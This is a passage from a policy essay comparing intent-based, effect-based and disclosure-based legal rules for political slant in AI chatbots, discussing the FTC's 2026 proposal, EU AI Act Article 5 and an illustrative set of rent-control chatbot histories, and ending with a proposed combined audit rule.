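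The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what they decide about the product. The law firm summary Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out how the FTC applies this to AI:

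1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and so imply that users will get the best answers the technology allows.
2. Users believe them. One developer found that people accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other objective is not giving users what they expect.
4. Unless the company tells them clearly, it is probably deceiving them.

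Under the FTC's proposal, the steering has to be deliberate, but the company can have any motive, such as promoting an ideology, responding to public pressure or obeying a state law. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the FTC generally sets aside "hallucinations", the false statements that models make because of technical limitations.

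A policy focused on intentional manipulation and misrepresentation would not cover slant that comes from raters' preferences or the balance of the web text. A company that finds a lean in its model and keeps it is harder to classify, because it didn't deliberately create the lean but can't easily blame technical limitations for something it could have fixed. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, criticises the focus on intent as too narrow.

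A company with a published stance would be safe only if users were likely to notice it, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to the FTC's summary, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), companies must make clear that they are putting other objectives ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect.

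Ordinary deception law already goes further than the proposal in one respect. A company that advertises politically neutral answers needs a reasonable basis for the claim, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose the company in history C advertised neutrality without ever testing its answers on housing. The advertisement could be deceptive even though nobody steered the model, and the lack of testing would be part of the case against the company.

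At the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register still listed the proposal as a proposed policy statement, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would not have the force of a regulation. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency issues.

### The dispute over the FTC's proposal

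The best argument for the proposal is that users can't see when an AI's answers are steered, but rely on them anyway. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) accepts that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers were pursuing something else. Sayyed also agrees that motive is irrelevant and that the FTC should treat hallucinations separately.

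But Sayyed thinks the FTC has assumed a promise that it needed to prove. Much of its evidence consists of slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which usually count in law as advertising puff. The 90% figure is evidence that people rely on the answers, but not of what they believe about the training. The FTC itself concedes that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. Sayyed wants surveys or similar evidence for each company. That seems right, and the FTC could fix the fault by asking users whether they think a chatbot's makers are trying to be even-handed.

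Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, cites a precedent against the implied promise. In the *International Harvester* case, which concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel, FTC staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commission refused to call the company's silence deceptive, because a seller is always silent about something, so the theory would have had virtually no limits. It instead treated the case as one of unfairness, which required it to look at the injuries. The new proposal doesn't rely on unfairness.

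Other critics say every model is steered. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) points out that developers can't turn a base model into a useful assistant without choosing which answers to reward, so there is no "unaltered" version for the FTC to protect. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) also says the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting a bias makes a system less accurate.

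These critics are right about the technology, but a deception case depends on a difference between what a company said and what it did, so it doesn't need an unaltered model. If a company promises both sides of the rent-control campaign equal help and secretly trains its chatbot to help one side more, it can't defend itself by saying that all training involves choices. The objection is much stronger when the supposed promise is "the best possible output", because then an official has to decide what the best answer about rent control would have been. Sayyed proposes limiting the policy to checkable claims, such as a claim that a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

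The proposal also looks one-sided. Its examples include "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices", while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Sayyed objects that a user who runs into an undisclosed safety refusal has been steered away from her objective in the same sense. The FTC could answer that people expect safety refusals but not political ones. That may well be true, but the FTC would need evidence about people's expectations, which the proposal lacks.

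The most serious objection concerns free speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the policy to a hypothetical one for newspapers. An agency would announce that papers imply they report the truth, and any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim would have to change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. The groups add that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the US Supreme Court said that the government has no business deciding "the right balance of private expression".

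Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly. Its rhetoric is about ideology in chatbots' answers, but its legal analysis covers only what companies claim about their chatbots. On this reading, a company could build a left-wing chatbot as long as it didn't claim or imply otherwise.

On that reading, the newspaper comparison fails for explicit promises. A newspaper that sold subscriptions by falsely promising that advertisers never saw its reviews in advance would have little ground to object if the FTC sued. But if merely selling a chatbot implies neutrality, every company with a point of view must carry a notice, and the comparison is fair. Sayyed notes that the courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects choices about training, and thinks a compulsory notice would have to stick to facts. The government could probably make a company state that it trains its chatbot to favour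 rent control, but would have more trouble making the company describe its design as ideological.

The FTC also suggests that Section 5 overrides state laws that require steering, and cites Colorado's AI law as its example. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) advises companies to check whether what they do to comply with such laws could count as suppressing accurate output. Moriarty and Sayyed each reply that a company can obey both the state and the FTC by disclosing what it has done.

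### "The objective, or the effect"

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators act without proving what a company intended. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, so adding "effect" removed the requirement that the distortion be intended.

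The word "purposefully" still makes intent partly relevant. The rule may not cover a technique that is manipulative by accident, though the Commission recognises in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data without any human intending it.

The other conditions matter more for political slant. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make one they would not otherwise have made. This must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Reading three accurate paragraphs in favour of rent control may change a voter's choice, but that is hard to call a significant harm to her or anyone else. The measured effects of ordinary slant are also small. Article 5 would probably not apply to any of the six rent-control companies. The most likely exception is the company whose owner gave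 the secret order, because he set out to deceive.

When authorities fine a company for breaking Article 5, they consider whether it acted intentionally or negligently. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom considers intent in much the same way when it fines British broadcasters.

Another part of the Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those "intended to be used" to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Read literally, this definition covers a company that openly sells a tool for persuading voters, but not an owner who never writes that purpose down.

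### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a general case against relying on intent. Many laws make liability depend on what somebody intended or knew, but Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. When a program causes harm, there may be nobody who had the required intent or knowledge, so a company could escape liability by giving a program work that a person used to do.

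Ayres and Balkin would therefore use objective standards, which don't require proof of what anyone actually intended. The law can presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose liability regardless of care. Responsibility falls on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program, not on the program itself.

They also address the usual reason for requiring a guilty mind in speech cases. The "actual malice" rule in defamation exists so that people can discuss public affairs without fear of ruin over an honest mistake. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. When ChatGPT falsely accused Mark Walters of embezzlement, OpenAI won the case partly because nobody there had seen the statement. Under an objective standard, the court would have asked whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to prevent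 such statements.

This approach adds little in history A, where a person intended the slant and the difficulty is proving it. It is much more useful in histories C and D, where nobody intended a slant. Under a duty of care, a court would ask whether the company tested its answers on housing and looked at who its raters were.

The presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions works less well. Researchers keep finding a left lean, so developers can now foresee one, and the law would treat them all as having intended it. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court refused to infer intent from foreseeability alone, though the effect on women was just as foreseeable.

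Ayres and Balkin's answer to the free speech problem is also incomplete, because liability can frighten a developer into silence even though it can't frighten a program. If a company risked a lawsuit over every slanted answer, it would probably make its chatbot refuse political questions. Defamation and copyright, two of their main subjects, also have reasonably clear definitions of a bad output, such as a false statement that harms someone's reputation or a copied passage. Slant has no such definition, so even under a duty of care, somebody must decide how large a lean a careful developer should have caught.

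### How each standard fails

In the invented set of 1,000 chatbots, 720 leaned on rent control, and somebody had intended the lean in 90 of them. An intent rule, even if perfectly enforced, would leave the other 630, or 88%, as they were. Real enforcement would miss more. If investigators needed a written instruction to win, and 60% of the owners who wanted a slant had left one, they would win 54 cases out of 720. They would also find an instruction at about six companies where a manager had only been trying to correct a lean in the other direction.

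An intent rule also gives companies a reason not to test their models for slant. Without testing, a company can truthfully say that it didn't mean the model to lean, and careful testing creates evidence that its accusers can use.

A rule based on intent can sometimes be applied without deciding what counts as neutral. People can object to a secret instruction to "present the measure favourably" without knowing the right split of answers. But the question of neutrality returns when a company is trying to correct a slant. Meta deliberately moved Llama 4 away from the left, and whether that added a political judgement or removed one depends on where you think the centre is.

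A rule based on effect can't avoid choosing a reference point. The rent-control chatbot argues for the measure in 70 answers out of 100. If the right number is 50, the excess is 20 answers. If the regulator uses the city's voters as the reference, 65% of whom favour the measure, the excess is 5. If it uses housing economists, 35% of whom favour it, the excess is 35. Whoever picks the reference point largely decides the case, and in a government agency that person may change after an election.

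Like an impact test, an effect rule tempts developers to split every answer 50–50. If the rule allows accuracy as a defence, somebody has to judge whether the answer is accurate. A rule based only on averages will miss tailoring to the user's party, which the Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT.

Measuring the effect on people, as Article 5 seems to require, is harder still. Velez and colleagues needed 3,160 voters and eight weeks to measure the influence of one hidden campaign about one topic. No regulator could do that for every topic and every new model.

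Disclosure rules avoid both problems because they don't require anyone to define neutrality or prove a bad purpose. But they work only if people read and understand the notice. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a warning cut belief change by about half, but the researchers showed it to everyone. If a chatbot's notice were equally effective on those who read it, and only one user in ten did, it would reduce the slant's total effect by about 5%.

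A warning that works also has a drawback. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message about ChatGPT's bias made people less willing to let it correct their mistaken beliefs. Vague warnings are worse, because a company can add "answers may reflect bias" to every page without telling anyone which way the bias runs. The FTC's draft sensibly wouldn't accept a general disclaimer.

A disclosure rule would have two gaps even if every user read the notice. A company can't disclose a slant it doesn't know about, so a rule that requires only disclosure gives it one more reason not to look for one. A notice also protects only the people who see it, and a landlord who has never used the chatbot still has to live with the result of the vote.

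### A combined rule

Each standard could do a different job within one rule:

1. *Effect triggers an inquiry.* Auditors from outside the company test chatbots with published questions. A large enough gap means that the company has to answer questions but doesn't yet put it in breach.
2. *The developer explains.* It can show that accuracy accounts for the gap, or that it has told users about its stance. Otherwise it has to produce the records that show where the slant came from.
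3. *Knowledge creates a duty to act.* Once the company has the results, from its own tests or the auditors', it has a fixed period to repair the slant, tell users about it or show that a repair would make the answers worse.
4. *Intent sets the penalty.* A company that ignores the duty pays a fine, and one that hid a slant it had ordered pays a much larger one.

The table applies the standards to the six histories. Here "effect alone" bans any lean that accuracy can't explain, and "disclosure alone" requires a company to tell users about any slant it knows of. In history F the company doesn't yet know about the planted pages.

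| Is the company in breach? | A: secret order | B: published stance | C: raters | D: web text | E: found and kept | F: planted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (federal purchases) | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Probably not | No |
| FTC proposal | Yes | Not if prominent | No | No | Unclear | No |
| EU Article 5 | Doubtful | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
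| Intent alone | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Effect alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure alone | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Combined rule | Yes, top penalty | Not if prominent | If it ignores the results | If it ignores the results | Yes | If it ignores the results |

A rule based only on intent would penalize a company that published its stance but clear one that left an unplanned slant in place. If only effect counted, a slant ordered in secret would be treated the same as one picked up from web text. The combined rule distinguishes between those two cases and also covers unplanned slants, but only after the company has had a chance to act.

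Under the combined rule, a company gains less by not knowing about slant in its system, because an auditor can tell it. Keeping no records makes a company safer under an intent rule, but it doesn't help here, because the company has to explain the gap in its system's results, as Texas had to explain the makeup of its grand juries. This is hard on an honest small developer with poor records, which is a reason to close the case if the developer fixes the slant promptly.

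Choosing the threshold for an inquiry would be difficult. If an inquiry began whenever at least 65 of 100 answers favoured the same side, a chatbot that truly favours rent control 70% of the time would trigger one in about 88% of tests, but one that favours it 60% of the time would do so in only 18%. A perfectly balanced chatbot would trigger one by chance about once in 280 tests. With ten chatbots and 150 topics, there would be roughly five false alarms per round. An auditor could remove most of them by repeating the test before contacting anyone. Real leans would take more work to investigate, because nearly every mainstream chatbot has one.

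The owner in history A could also answer the first inquiry by blaming the raters and retraining the model. He would avoid the larger penalty unless somebody found his order. Users would at least get balanced answers, and the auditors could return in six months to check whether the slant had come back.

In the United States, the free speech objection applies in full if a government agency runs the tests, because officials would be measuring the balance of private speech and demanding explanations for it. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the executive order may well be lawful for models the government buys. Federal contracts are therefore the easiest place to try a combined rule. The budget office would have to move bias tests and system prompts from Vought's optional list to the required one and set a deadline for repairs. Elsewhere, a company could volunteer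 for outside tests and publicly promise to act on the results. The FTC could then enforce that promise like any other advertising claim.
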